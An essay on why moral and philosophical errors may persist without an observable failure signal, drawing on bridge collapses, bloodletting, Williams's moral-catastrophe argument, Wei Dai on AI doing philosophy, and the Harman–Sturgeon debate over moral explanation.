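# Why moral and philosophical errors may produce no observable failure signal

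## How errors usually come to light, and the kinds of claim at issue

People usually discover they were wrong when a forecast fails, a machine breaks, two of their beliefs turn out to contradict each other, or someone complains. In each case, the error causes an observable event that gives people reason to correct it. Such an event is a failure signal, and the route by which an error could produce one, such as prediction or complaint, is a channel.

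Errors in ethics and philosophy are mistaken conclusions about what is right, what is owed to others, what morality is, or how to do philosophy. These errors may produce no observable failure signal. The members of a society can believe for centuries that some people are fit to be property, and still bring in their harvests and run their courts without meeting anything they would recognise as a refutation. Philosophers disagree about how general this problem is and about what, if anything, could replace the missing signal.

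### The correction loop

Ordinary correction has five steps:

1. Someone acts on a belief.
2. The action has effects.
3. Someone observes the effects.
4. Someone compares the effects with what the belief led people to expect.
5. Someone with the power to do so changes the belief, or the practice that rests on it.

If any step fails, the error remains. People can learn from an effect only if someone observes it and did not expect it.

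A footbridge at Florida International University in Miami collapsed in 2018, and investigators traced the collapse to an error in the design calculations. The fullest account is *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. FIGG Bridge Engineers, the firm that designed the bridge, underestimated the sideways force on the joint where two of the concrete struts met the deck. Its figure was too low by about 850 kips, or 46 percent (a kip is a thousand pounds of force). One of FIGG's computer models had put the force at about 2,000 kips, but the designers relied on two others, which gave less than 1,000.

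They also overrated the strength of the joint. The weight of a bridge like this one pushes the joint sideways, but it also presses the joint down onto the deck, which helps it hold. A cautious designer assumes a high weight when calculating the push and a low weight when calculating the grip. FIGG assumed a high weight for both. As a result, the plans called for 4.8 square inches of reinforcing steel across the joint, when it needed roughly 13 more.

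The effects began on 24 February 2018, when the span first had to carry its own weight and cracks opened at the joint. The construction and inspection firms saw and reported them. The fourth step went wrong when FIGG's engineer in charge repeatedly told the other firms that the cracks were of no safety concern. Engineers often accept cracks of up to about 0.4 millimetres in reinforced concrete, and these grew to more than forty times that width. On 15 March, while a crew was tightening steel rods inside one of the struts to deal with the cracking, the span fell onto the road. Six people died and ten were injured.

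After that, the comparison was easy. The Federal Highway Administration built four separate models of the bridge, and all four gave a force on the joint of between 1,806 and 1,846 kips. The NTSB recommended that FIGG train its staff in the calculation it had got wrong, and that Florida require outside reviewers to check the forces at every joint of bridges in this class. A July 2019 Florida law required the state's transport department to review the designs of projects that cross its land.

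Two human checks failed. The engineer dismissed the cracks, and the outside reviewer, Louis Berger, cut its fee from $110,000 to $61,000 and then did not analyse the joints. The error still came to light because the force on the joint did not depend on anybody's opinion of it, the effects grew until nobody could explain them away, and nobody disputed that a collapsed bridge was a failure.

The reputation of the people in charge makes little difference to how such errors come to light. When the span of the Quebec Bridge was lengthened from 488 to 549 metres during design, the Phoenix Bridge Company did not recalculate the weight. According to Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge collapse*, the true weight was 18 percent above the calculated one. Theodore Cooper, the project's eminent consulting engineer, estimated that the mistake raised the stresses by seven percent, and he let the work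 go on. In August 1907 the bowing in one of the bridge's main members grew from 19 to 57 millimetres in two weeks. Cooper's site inspector was convinced that the bowing was new, but Cooper and the company had attributed it to old damage. Engineers Ireland reports that Cooper finally ordered a halt on 29 August, and that the bridge collapsed that evening, killing 75 workers.

The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) traced the collapse to the defective design of the lower chords, the long members along the bottom of the structure. An error in calculating the bridge's weight hastened the collapse, and would have condemned the bridge even if the chords had been sound. The report also found that Cooper's record had justified the complete confidence that everyone placed in him. A new board of engineers later concluded that no part of the old structure was usable and started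 again with a different design (Griggs, 2016, *Quebec Bridge, part 2*).

### Where a moral error leaves the loop

A planter in a slave society might believe that what happens to enslaved people gives nobody a moral reason to do anything. He is a useful example because hardly any reader will need persuading that he is wrong.

The planter acts on his belief by working people past exhaustion and selling their children. The effects are terrible. The people subjected to them see them most fully, but the planter sees a good deal too. So far his error has gone through the same steps of the loop as FIGG's. The fourth step is to compare what happened with what he expected. He expected a good harvest and expected the people he treated this way to suffer, and both happened. He believed that their suffering did not matter, and no amount of suffering contradicts that belief. Since everything turned out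 as he expected, the loop stops there for him.

Some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that the planter judges a way of running things by the sum

Σ wᵢuᵢ

where uᵢ is how well or badly life goes for person i, and wᵢ is the weight that person i gets. Say that ten free people each gain 2 units and a hundred enslaved people each lose 5. If everyone has a weight of 1, the total is 20 − 500 = −480. If the enslaved have a weight of 0, the total is +20. Let their losses double, from 5 to 10, and the planter's total is still +20. Observation can correct his estimates of the u's. The w's he brings to the observation himself, and they settle in advance which results he will regard as bad. FIGG's error concerned something like a u. (Plenty of moral theories do not add up benefits and losses at all, but each of them still has to settle who gets consideration, and the same difficulty arises there.)

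Defenders of slavery seldom relied on the moral claim alone. They also made factual claims, for instance that enslaved people felt pain less keenly or could not manage a free life, and these can be refuted like any other factual claim. Refuting them takes away reasons people gave for the moral belief, which makes it harder to defend, but its defenders may still keep it by finding other reasons or holding it without any.

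The other complication is that the planter is not the only person making comparisons. The people he enslaved did not share his belief and could easily see that something had gone badly wrong. For them the loop stops at the fifth step, because they lacked the power to change the practice. Whether what they knew and said amounts to a failure signal for everyone else is a harder question, and it has a long history. The example of one planter also doesn't establish that moral beliefs in general lack a fourth step, which would take an argument that some people dispute.

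### Kind and wicked learning environments

In 2001 the psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced a distinction between "kind" learning environments and "wicked" ones, in which experience fails to correct people. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) defines a kind environment as one where feedback is accurate, plentiful and directly connects outcomes to the relevant judgements or actions. In a wicked environment, feedback is poor, misleading or missing. On this account, a kind environment is necessary for accurate intuitions but not sufficient, since people can still combine good information badly.

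That definition does not mention the speed of feedback, but people who borrow the terms often add it. The addition is natural, because even accurate feedback is of little use to someone who has retired by the time it arrives. *Is teaching a wicked game*, a post on the education blog Learning Spy, counts delay among the faults of the feedback that teachers receive.

Hogarth's standard example is a New York physician of the early twentieth century who was known for spotting typhoid before anyone else could. He felt patients' tongues to make his diagnosis, and he was invariably right, but he was also carrying the infection from one mouth to the next on his hands. He had plenty of feedback, and every time he compared his prediction with the outcome, his false belief grew stronger, because his examination had caused the illness that seemed to confirm it. In a passage that the Learning Spy post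 quotes, Hogarth remarks that a weather forecaster is in a better position, since a forecast does not change the weather.

The 2015 paper turns this into a general scheme. It separates the setting in which people learn something from the setting in which they apply it, and asks how well the information in the two settings matches. The running example is a personnel manager who uses a test to select staff. If the test tracks performance, perfectly or with some random noise, the environment is kind. It becomes wicked when the mismatch is systematic:

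- The firm hires only high scorers, so the manager never learns how low scorers would have done.
- The pool of applicants changes and the manager does not notice.
- New recruits get excellent mentors, so they do well whether or not the test is any good.
- The manager goes by something unrelated to performance, such as looks.

Hogarth and colleagues point out that larger samples may not help in such cases. A manager who hires by the same rule for thirty years will be missing the same evidence throughout.

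Slave societies were wicked environments in at least two of these ways. Data were missing because planters' accounts dealt mainly with yields and prices and left out most of what the work did to the workers. Several American states also made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, and defenders of slavery cited their lack of learning as proof that they were incapable of it. The laws had helped cause that lack of learning, much as the typhoid doctor caused the infections he predicted.

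Both of these failures, though, protect factual beliefs from correction. The personnel manager is trying to predict job performance, and he could test his predictions by hiring applicants at random and giving none of them special treatment. Those data would reveal his error. But the planter could have a full and accurate record of what every person on his land goes through and still believe that none of it matters. The scheme assumes there is an outcome against which to score a judgement, and it is disputed whether moral beliefs have one.

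The same gap limits the remedy Hogarth and colleagues favour, which is to build kind environments deliberately. In earlier experiments by Hogarth and Soyer, people who watched simulated sequences of chance outcomes then gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that most people get wrong. But whoever builds such a simulator has to know the process that generates the outcomes, and nobody can specify that process for a disputed moral question without first taking a side.

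### Four kinds of claim

The planter's case, like most disputes about moral error, depends on telling moral beliefs apart from the factual beliefs around them. There are four kinds of claim to distinguish, and recreational fishing provides an example of each.

Factual claims describe how the world is, including the consequences of actions. "A hooked trout feels pain" is a factual claim, but no instrument measures a trout's pain the way a gauge measures a load. Some factual questions are therefore not verifiable, meaning that no observation, proof or later event can settle them.

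"It is wrong to hook trout for sport" is a normative claim, one about what is right, good or owed. Philosophers also use the word for claims about what people ought to believe or would be rational to do, but the moral kind is what matters for the planter. Many disagreements that look normative are really factual. If two people disagree about angling only because one of them thinks trout feel nothing, good evidence about trout ought to settle the matter. A rough test is to ask whether they would still disagree if both knew all the facts. A moral error in the strict sense can persist even when the person making it knows all the facts.

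"If hooking trout for sport is wrong, it would be wrong even if everyone approved of it" is a metaethical claim. Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean, whether they can be true and how anyone could know them. A position in metaethics does not by itself settle whether to go fishing. Two people can agree, for example, that angling is wrong but disagree about what its wrongness consists in.

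Finally, some claims are metaphilosophical, meaning that they concern what philosophy is and which of its methods are sound. One example is "when a moral theory clashes with a firm intuition about a particular case, the theory should give way." If a theory condemns angling, someone who accepts this claim may reject the theory because angling seems so obviously harmless, while someone who doesn't may keep the theory and stop fishing. An error in a metaphilosophical claim affects both the conclusions people draw and the standards by which they would check them.

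The debate between moral realists and anti-realists bears directly on what a moral error is. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants, and anti-realists deny this. Anti-realist views include error theory, expressivism and constructivism, though not all philosophers classify constructivism this way. It counts as anti-realist on this definition because it makes moral truth depend on what people would accept or endorse from some suitable standpoint. If realism is true, everyone alive could be wrong about the same moral question at the same time. Anti-realists disagree about whether that is possible.

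## The argument that moral and philosophical errors go unnoticed

Some philosophers suspect that the planter is a typical case, and that moral and philosophical mistakes in general can continue without anything happening to expose them. In premises, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Except by luck, people correct an error only if it produces a failure signal.
2. An error produces a failure signal only if it causes an effect that somebody observes and recognises as a failure.
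3. A purely moral or philosophical error need not cause any effect of that kind.
4. Therefore a purely moral or philosophical error can persist indefinitely.

The first premise needs its exception because false beliefs also disappear for reasons unrelated to their being false, such as a doctrine going out of fashion or its last believers dying. "Indefinitely" means that nothing about the error itself limits how long it can last, not that it lasts forever. "Purely" restricts the argument to mistakes that would remain even if the person had every fact right.

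The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks moral errors do come to light has to reject one of them. People who think observation reveals moral errors will deny the third premise, because they think moral facts affect what happens and anyone who gets them wrong will eventually be surprised. People who think inconsistency reveals moral errors will also deny it, since a person's mistaken belief may contradict another of their beliefs, and they can notice this without any outside event.

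Complaints and expert criticism are harder cases for the argument. Mistreated people complain, and philosophers who argue badly receive objections, so these errors do have observable effects. But the planter heard many complaints, and a philosopher can always decide that an objection is mistaken. Anyone who cites complaints or objections against the argument has to show that the people who could correct the error would recognise them as signs of failure, which is the condition in the second premise.

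Competition between societies challenges the first premise. If societies with bad norms tend to shrink, lose wars or lose people to their neighbours, those norms could die out for reasons other than luck, even if nobody recognised them as bad.

### Hands and philosophy

At the start of 2024, AI image generators were known for drawing hands with six fingers or two thumbs. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety and philosophical method, used this as an analogy for philosophical work by AI. Hands are hard for a machine to learn because they take many poses, are usually partly hidden, and are tiny and blurred in most pictures. Dai still expected the problem to be solved, because anyone can see at a glance that a hand is wrong. Developers therefore get quick feedback, and they can also use knowledge of anatomy or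 take more photographs.

Dai thinks philosophy has the same difficulties without the remedies. Good examples are scarce, and much of what is called philosophy is no help. Nobody can quickly produce more good examples or say explicitly what makes them good, and it is hard to tell how well an attempt has gone. Image generators have improved since he wrote, so his example is dated, but the contrast still holds. A child can see that a generated hand has six fingers, while professional philosophers have argued for decades over whether it is ever right to kill one person to save five, and more information about the five would not settle it.

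In a comment under the post, Dai also worries about partial progress. Almost nobody then trusted AI systems to do philosophy, because they were plainly bad at it. If they came to look better without being better, many more people might trust them and be hard to talk out of it. Human philosophers can mislead people in the same way, since readers can judge how fluent an argument is much more easily than whether its conclusion is true.

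Bentham's Bulldog gives a good reply to Dai in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought. The essay agrees that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable, but argues that people are better at recognising good philosophy than at producing it. For example, it is easier to tell that the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit did very good work than to do work at his level. If this is true in general, bad philosophy does have an effect that competent judges recognise, and the third premise is too strong.

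I think this reply works for bad reasoning but less well for false conclusions. What readers recognise in Parfit is largely skill, and Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the ideal Kantian might be no better or worse a philosopher than the ideal utilitarian. Where the two disagree, at least one is wrong, and a judge who went by skill couldn't tell which.

### Williams on how likely such errors are

The four premises show only that undetected errors are possible. Evan Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that his own society is probably making at least one. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious wrongdoing (closer to death or slavery than to an insult) that happens on a large scale and for which many members of the society share responsibility. He assumes moral realism and addresses his argument to other realists.

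Williams argues by induction from the past. He thinks nearly every society has done terrible things while thinking well of itself. The Romans congratulated themselves on being civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and kept slaves. We are in much the same position, because we can see how much our values have improved but not how much they still need to. Some generation may eventually get everything right, but Williams expects that generation's parents to have got nearly everything right. His own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted, so his generation is probably not the one.

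He admits that he is no historian and that this is largely his impression, though few readers will dispute it. A more serious problem is that people eventually recognised every error on his list. The list therefore can't show that moral errors persist indefinitely, and if anything it is a record of people discovering them. It also can't show that people discover every error, since it would leave out any that nobody has noticed. It does support the weaker claim that whole societies can make terrible moral mistakes for centuries and feel no more mistaken than we do.

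In the disjunctive argument, which does not rely on history, Williams asks readers to imagine that all their favourite causes have triumphed. Even then, society would have to be right about whose interests count, how to weigh them against each other, how severely to punish, and what it owes to the distant poor and future generations. Society could err in opposite directions on many of these questions. If human fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States has tolerated the equivalent of about a million murders a year. If consciousness is what matters and pigs have even a hundredth as much as humans, the slaughter of a hundred million pigs a year may be a catastrophe. If neither fetuses nor pigs count, about a million women a year are carrying accidental pregnancies to term, severely disrupting their own plans, perhaps because their culture has taught them a falsehood.

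Suppose that there are 15 such practices, and that we are 95 percent confident of each that it is not catastrophic. If the 15 are independent, the probability that we are right about all of them is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

which leaves a chance of about 54 percent that at least one is a catastrophe. We could be confident about every practice taken singly and still have to bet that one of them is terribly wrong.

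That figure depends on the 15 being independent, and moral views seldom are. Someone who is wrong about pigs because they use a bad test of who counts may well be wrong about fetuses for the same reason. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that our whole way of forming moral judgements is faulty. If it is, each practice has a 32 percent chance of being catastrophic, and if it isn't, each has a 2 percent chance. The chance for any single practice is still 5 percent (0.1 × 0.32 + 0.9 × 0.02), but the chance of at least one catastrophe drops to about 33 percent.

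Other errors exclude each other. We can't be punishing criminals both more harshly than they deserve and more leniently than their victims deserve. As Williams points out, this makes his figure conservative, although accounting for such pairs raises it by only about one point.

| How the 15 possible errors are related | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| All occur together or not at all | 5% |
| One-in-ten chance of a shared fault, as described | 33% |
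| Independent | 54% |
| Seven opposed pairs and one single error, otherwise independent | 55% |
| No two can occur together | 75% |

The expected number of catastrophes is the same in every row, 15 × 0.05 = 0.75, and only their clustering differs. With the shared fault, we are more likely to be guilty of none, but if our way of judging is faulty, we should expect nearly five at once.

The total depends on the inputs as much as on the dependence between practices. With a 1 percent chance for each of 15 independent practices, it falls to 14 percent, and with 30 practices at 5 percent it rises to 79 percent. Williams thinks that a full list would have far more than 15 entries, and that some deserve much more than 5 percent. There may also be catastrophes that nobody has thought of. Dai discussed a similar idea, "illegible problems", in an interview for Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*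 in 2026. I doubt that anyone can say whether 5 percent is a reasonable figure. A weather forecaster who gives a 5 percent chance of rain on a hundred days can count how many were wet, but nobody can check a set of moral estimates that way.

If the four premises are right, the passage of time does not help reveal purely moral errors either. Forty years of carrying traffic is good evidence that a bridge is well designed, because a flaw would probably have become visible by now. But forty years without visible problems is no evidence against a purely moral error, because the error would not have caused any.

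### Two thousand years of bloodletting

Factual errors can also stay hidden for a long time, so perhaps moral errors differ from them only in degree. Doctors bled patients for about two thousand years, and *Once upon a time, inflammation* lists Hippocrates, Galen, Avicenna and Maimonides as supporters of the practice. Ambroise Paré, physician to Charles IX of France, bled a young man 27 times in four days and described the case so that young surgeons would be less shy about drawing blood. Guy Patin, briefly dean of the Paris medical school in the seventeenth century, declared that no other remedy worked so many miracles, and he bled his wife twelve times for pleurisy and his son twenty times for a fever.

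Both men had seen the results of bleeding, but many patients recover from a fever whatever the treatment, and a doctor who bled all his patients had no unbled ones to compare them with. Some doctors came to understand this. One speaker in the *Abstract of the Proceedings of the Buffalo Medical Association* agreed that when a disease tends to get better by itself, the proportion of recoveries is no test of the treatment. But he denied that anyone had shown vigorous pneumonia to be such a disease, so he did not accept that the principle counted against bleeding.

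The French physician Pierre Louis (1787–1872) made progress by counting his patients' outcomes. According to the figures in *An Essay on Clinical Instruction*, 18 of the 41 pneumonia patients bled within the first four days of the illness died (44 percent), compared with nine of the 36 bled later (25 percent). Louis called this result frightful. The test was flawed because it compared early bleeding with late bleeding rather than with none, and with only 77 patients the gap could be due to chance. Louis concluded only that bleeding had a very limited effect on the course of pneumonia, and the modern analysis in *P. C. A. Louis and the birth of clinical epidemiology* (1996) supports this conclusion.

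A better design may already have existed. In 1816 Alexander Lesassier Hamilton, an army surgeon, described an experiment in which three surgeons admitted 366 sick soldiers in rotation, and one of the three bled his patients. Milne and Chalmers discuss his account in *Alexander Lesassier Hamilton's 1816 report of a controlled trial of bloodletting* (2015). In the James Lind Library's version of the article, they acknowledge that Hamilton may have made the trial up but find it remarkable that he thought to describe it in those terms.

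The objection is partly right. A doctor in 1650 had no more sense of being wrong than the planter did, and his error lasted longer than most moral errors. But Patin and his critics would have agreed that a treatment that killed more people than it saved was bad. Nobody had counted how many it killed and saved, and once somebody did, the results were relevant to a question both sides understood in the same way. No count would have had that effect on the planter, because he did not accept that what he was doing to people was a reason against doing it.

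However, the doctors' shared standard was itself a moral one. They all agreed that it is bad when patients die, so they never had to argue for it, but they did not learn it by observation. People on opposite sides of a moral dispute also share standards, sometimes nearly all of them and sometimes very few, so to that extent medical and moral disputes differ in degree.

### Errors of fact mixed with errors of value

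Many of the worst moral errors in history came with false factual beliefs, which people can check. If nearly all serious moral errors are like that, the argument about purely moral errors could be sound but apply to few serious errors.

Williams compares two anti-Semites. One advocates genocide because he believes it is a just punishment for rejecting Jesus, the other because he believes all Jews belong to a conspiracy to overthrow civilisation. Williams thinks neither is much guiltier than the other. But the second man's error is much easier to correct, because evidence can refute the conspiracy theory, whereas no evidence about what Jews have done can refute the first man's idea of a just punishment.

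Most practices depend on several beliefs, so reformers have several places to start. In another of Williams's examples, people who want to stop killing dolphins need to know that it is wrong to kill self-aware beings unnecessarily, that dolphins are self-aware, that certain fishing nets kill them, and how to feed people without those nets. Only the first is a moral claim. The objection therefore gives real grounds for hope where people sincerely base a practice on factual mistakes, but less where defenders who lose one factual argument can look for another, as with slavery.

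Some of the factual beliefs are also impossible to check. Williams raises the possibility that the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain, might let a dominant consciousness in one half give orders to a subordinate one in the other, rather than uniting them in a single mind. In that case there would be 300 million slaves in the United States whom nobody had noticed. He doesn't claim this is likely. If it were true, our mistake would be entirely factual, and it is hard to think of an observation that would expose it.

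A moral error can also keep people from checking facts that would be easy to check. A planter who gave the people he enslaved no moral weight had no reason, by his own values, to find out how much they suffered, however wrong his beliefs about it were. If he had given them a hundredth of the weight he gave his family, their suffering would have mattered to him, but only a hundredth as much as the same suffering in his family.

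## Whether moral facts affect anything we can observe

The argument that moral errors go unnoticed depends on its third premise, that a purely moral error need not cause any effect people would recognise as a failure. Much of the modern debate about whether moral facts have observable effects goes back to the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who argued in 1977 that we never seem to need moral facts to explain anything we observe.

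### The proton and the cat

Harman's *Ethics and observation* (1977) starts by testing the principle that if you must choose between five people alive and one dead, or one alive and five dead, you should choose the first. A doctor has six accident victims and can save either the most badly injured one or the other five. She seems right to save the five, which supports the principle. But suppose she has five patients who each need a different organ, and a healthy man in Room 306, in for routine tests, is a perfect match. The principle implies that she should cut him up for his organs. Surely she must not, so the principle fails this test.

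This test compared a principle with our reactions to an imagined case. Physicists use thought experiments too, but they can also run laboratory experiments, and Harman asks whether ethics has anything comparable.

Harman accepts that people can see wrongness. If you turn a corner and find children pouring petrol on a cat and setting it alight, you don't have to work out that this is wrong. You see it as wrong partly because of moral views you already hold, but you also need to know a lot about cats and fire to see a burning cat rather than patches of light. All observation depends on some theory, so moral observation is no worse off in that respect.

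Harman focuses on how we explain the observer's judgement. In his example, a physicist is watching a cloud chamber, a container of vapour in which charged particles leave visible trails. She sees a trail and immediately thinks that a proton has gone by. The proton caused the trail, the trail reflected light into her eyes, and her training led her to judge as she did. If her expectations would have produced the same thought even without a proton, the thought would not be evidence of one.

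In Harman's example, a passer-by sees children set fire to a cat and judges that they are doing wrong. The fire, the light reaching his eyes and the moral sense he got from his upbringing seem to explain his judgement fully. Adding that the act really was wrong explains nothing further about why he thought so. Harman admits that a moral principle might explain why the act was wrong, but that is different from explaining why anyone believed it was. Even if the children burned the cat precisely because it was wrong, he thinks what moved them was their belief that it was wrong.

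Numbers, like moral facts, can't affect anyone's eyes. But physicists need mathematics to explain what they observe, so observation supports mathematics indirectly. Harman thinks basic moral principles lack even this indirect support.

Harvard's *The Explanatory Argument for Nihilism* (2022), a set of lecture notes, reconstructs the argument roughly like this:

1. A non-moral fact is evidence for a moral fact only if it entails the moral fact, or if the moral fact is part of the best explanation of it.
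2. The best explanation of a non-moral fact never includes a moral one.
3. No non-moral fact entails a moral fact.
4. So we cannot have evidence for any moral fact.
5. So there are no moral facts.

The last step is weak because a fact can exist without anyone ever having evidence of it. For example, the number of trilobites alive on a particular morning was either odd or even, though nobody will ever have evidence about which. But the fourth step alone implies that observation can't correct moral errors, whether or not moral facts exist.

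Harman does not conclude that there are no moral facts. Facts about the average American never explain what we observe about a particular American, but we have evidence for them because we can define them in terms of facts about individual Americans. Perhaps moral facts are also made up of ordinary facts, such as facts about people's interests. If so, the second premise is false. In 1977, Harman worried that nobody could say precisely how to define moral facts in terms of ordinary ones.

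### Sturgeon's counterfactual test

The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon replied in *Moral explanations* (1985) that we appeal to moral facts in explanations all the time. He proposed a test, described in the teaching notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*. If a fact is completely irrelevant to an event, the event would have happened even without it. So to find out whether a moral fact matters, we ask what would have happened had it been different.

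If Hitler had not been morally depraved, he would have lacked the racism, paranoia and self-importance that led him to order the extermination of the Jews. He would not have given the order, and we would probably not think him depraved. By this test, his depravity helps explain both what he did and what we believe about him.

Another of Sturgeon's examples is Midshipman Woodworth, who was supposed to lead a rescue of the Donner Party, a group of settlers trapped in the Sierra Nevada in the winter of 1846–47. Instead, he spent his time arranging his own comforts. Sturgeon explains this by saying that Woodworth was "no damned good". According to Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022), this means he was vain and indecisive, didn't follow through on his commitments, and didn't care what happened to the people he was sent to help. A better man would have organised a proper search.

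The cat case works the same way. For the children's act not to have been wrong, they would have had to do something else, such as stroke the cat, and the passer-by would not have condemned that. But if he hates children and assumes that any who are having fun must be up to no good, he would have condemned them whatever they did. In that case, as Sturgeon would agree, the wrongness of the act plays no part in explaining his judgement. Sturgeon thinks that whether someone's moral judgements respond to moral facts is usually an empirical question.

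All these answers change the moral fact by changing what people did. Sturgeon assumes that two acts alike in every non-moral respect must also be alike morally, so the act could not have been innocent in any other way. But Harman may have been asking a stranger question, which is whether the passer-by would still have thought the act was wrong if the children had burned the cat exactly as they did, with the same pain and for the same fun, and it had not been wrong. Sturgeon concedes that the passer-by would.

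He then points out that physics does no better when tested this way. If the physicist's background theory were badly wrong, and such trails had nothing to do with protons, she would still have looked at the trail and thought "proton". So moral and physical facts either both pass the test or both fail it.

This reply works well for a single observation but less well over time. If the physicist's theory is badly wrong, some of its other predictions will probably fail too. She can put the chamber in a magnetic field, which bends the paths of charged particles, and check whether the trail curves as a proton's should. In the moral case we have stipulated that every non-moral fact stays the same, including the result of every later experiment, so no later result could surprise someone whose moral view is wrong. Two physical theories can also agree about every possible observation, but physicists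 usually have to search for such pairs. The planter and an abolitionist could agree about everything that would ever happen on the plantation without any contrivance.

### Which side begs the question

A defender of Harman would object that the counterfactual test assumes what he wanted evidence for, because to apply it we have to assume that there are moral facts and that cruelty makes an act wrong. Suppose a villager thinks that hurting a cat is ill-omened, and we assume that there are omens and that harming a cat makes an act ill-omened. Then if the act had not been ill-omened, the children would not have been hurting the cat, and the villager would not have judged it ill-omened. Ill omens therefore pass the test even though they don't exist.

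Sturgeon can answer that we have much better reasons to think cruelty is wrong than the villager has to believe in omens. That seems right, but we did not get those reasons from the test.

He also argues, according to Cline's *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin* (2015), that only someone already sceptical about morality will find Harman's contrast convincing. Harman lets the physicist assume that her theory is roughly true but doesn't let the passer-by assume the same about his moral views. If Harman allowed both assumptions, the proton and the wrongness would be equally good explanations.

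Both objections are somewhat persuasive, and they suggest the test can't settle whether moral facts exist. It can show, though, that someone who already accepts a roughly correct morality may reasonably treat their own reactions as evidence.

Defenders of Harman also argue that moral facts never add anything to an explanation. Hitler acted on his beliefs and desires, they say, and once we know what those were, saying that he was depraved explains nothing more. Sturgeon answers that Hitler's depravity consisted in having those beliefs and desires, so we can't remove the depravity and keep them.

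He also thinks the objection would discredit far more than ethics. Every belief and desire depends on physical states of a brain, so by the same reasoning the neurons explain what a person did, and "because he wanted revenge" adds nothing. A gene is an arrangement of atoms, so "because she inherited this gene" adds nothing either. We would have to give up psychological and biological explanations, which few of Harman's defenders want to do. Cline makes this point against Judith Thomson, who argued that a person's rudeness explains nothing beyond what the underlying behaviour explains, but who doesn't seem to want to give up psychological states.

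Harman needs a test that accepts genes but excludes moral wrongness, and his 1977 discussion of colour suggests one. Physicists could in principle explain colour vision by mentioning only surfaces, light and nerves. In practice we still say that a thing looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue, since the purely physical explanation would be far too long. Mentioning colours is justified because it simplifies explanations. Harman thinks mentioning moral facts never simplifies them, because it is always more accurate to mention people's moral views instead.

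Whether moral facts affect anything we can observe depends on the example. "He was depraved" is a poor explanation of the Holocaust, and Brian Leiter, whom Cline cites, says it restates what needs explaining. Racial oppression is a much better explanation of the unrest in apartheid South Africa. The government oppressed people through pass laws, evictions and police violence, and there would probably still have been unrest if it had used somewhat different methods. "Oppression" names what those methods have in common, just as "pain" names something that different nervous systems can share. A reply in Leiter's style would be that people protested because they *perceived* oppression, but the obvious reason they perceived it is that they were oppressed.

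But this may not be a moral explanation. Cline's own objection relies on work by the philosopher Pekka Väyrynen on words such as "cruel" and "oppressive", which seem to describe and condemn at once. Väyrynen argues that the condemnation comes from values that speakers usually share and take for granted, not from the meaning of the words. If he is right, "oppression" explains the unrest only through its descriptive meaning. A defender of apartheid could then accept the explanation and still think the system was justified, just as the planter could accept a full account of why people ran away from him.

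### Discontent as a feedback mechanism

In *Moral realism*, Peter Railton (1986) tries to show how moral facts could change behaviour over time, which is closer to what a failure signal requires. He begins with what is good for one person. In his example, as retold by the blog Atheist Ethicist (2016), a dehydrated tourist called Lonnie can drink either milk or water. Whatever he believes or wants, the water would make him feel better and the milk would make him feel worse. After a few such experiences he can learn to choose water. So a person who is wrong about what is good for him can find out from how he feels.

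Railton then extends the idea to groups. He identifies what is morally right with what people would rationally approve of if they counted everyone's interests equally and had full and vivid information. A society can fall short of this standard just as Lonnie can fall short of his own good. The mechanism goes roughly as follows:

1. A social arrangement neglects the interests of some group.
2. Its members live worse than they would under a fairer arrangement.
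3. They become discontented, and may strike, riot, leave or refuse to cooperate.
4. This makes the arrangement costly for others to maintain.
5. People change the norms so as to take more account of the group's interests.

Railton thinks that injustice can help explain a rebellion, as in "they rebelled because the arrangement was unjust." He compares this to saying that a roof collapsed under snow because the rafters ought to have been thicker. "Ought" belongs in that explanation because the weight of the snow determined how thick the rafters had to be, and the builder used thinner ones.

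If he is right, then over long periods norms should come to protect more kinds of people, and people should increasingly defend those norms by appeal to human interests rather than divine command. Norms should come closest to impartiality where nearly everyone has a similar stake and similar power, so rules against murder and theft would be widespread, while fair treatment of a weak minority would come late. Discontent should depend on how people actually fare, not only on whether somebody has told them that they are badly treated. Centuries of severe neglect without pressure for change would count against the theory, at least in a society where people were free to organise.

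But pressure depends on power as well as interests. In the earlier arithmetic, slavery benefited ten free people by 2 units each and harmed a hundred enslaved people by 5 each, so abolition would give the enslaved 500 units and take 20 from the free. If everyone counts equally, as Railton's standard requires, abolition is far better. Now suppose each free person can exert 30 times as much pressure on the government as each enslaved person. Then the pressure is 600 units for keeping slavery and 500 for abolishing it. In this toy model, slavery survives whenever the ratio of power is above 25. Slaveholders are also discontented when they lose what they regard as property, and their discontent affects the norms too. Railton doesn't claim that progress is inevitable, and he can allow for setbacks of this kind. But if both justice and power move the norms, an observer can't tell from a change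 in the norms alone which of the two was responsible.

The planter could accept all five steps and conclude that he needs more overseers. The mechanism doesn't show that neglecting people's interests is wrong, because that claim comes from Railton's definition of rightness. The definition may still be correct, even if the planter can sensibly question it. As Harman observed, a person ignorant of chemistry can sensibly ask whether water is H₂O, and this does not show that it isn't. But the revolt is evidence about people's interests, and the planter needs some other reason to accept that rightness depends on them.

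### Luco on moral progress

Andrés Luco argues in *How Moral Facts Cause Moral Progress* (2019) that objective moral facts, which he takes to be natural facts, are at least partly responsible for some morally progressive changes, such as the abolition of slavery, the spread of democracy and greater equality for women. Sturgeon had suggested something similar to explain why organised opposition to slavery arose mainly in Britain, France and their present or former colonies in North America. He thought slavery in North America was much worse than earlier forms in Latin America. The historical claims in such explanations can be wrong, and Sturgeon's comparison is open to doubt, since enslaved people on Brazilian sugar estates died faster than they had children, while the enslaved population of the United States grew.

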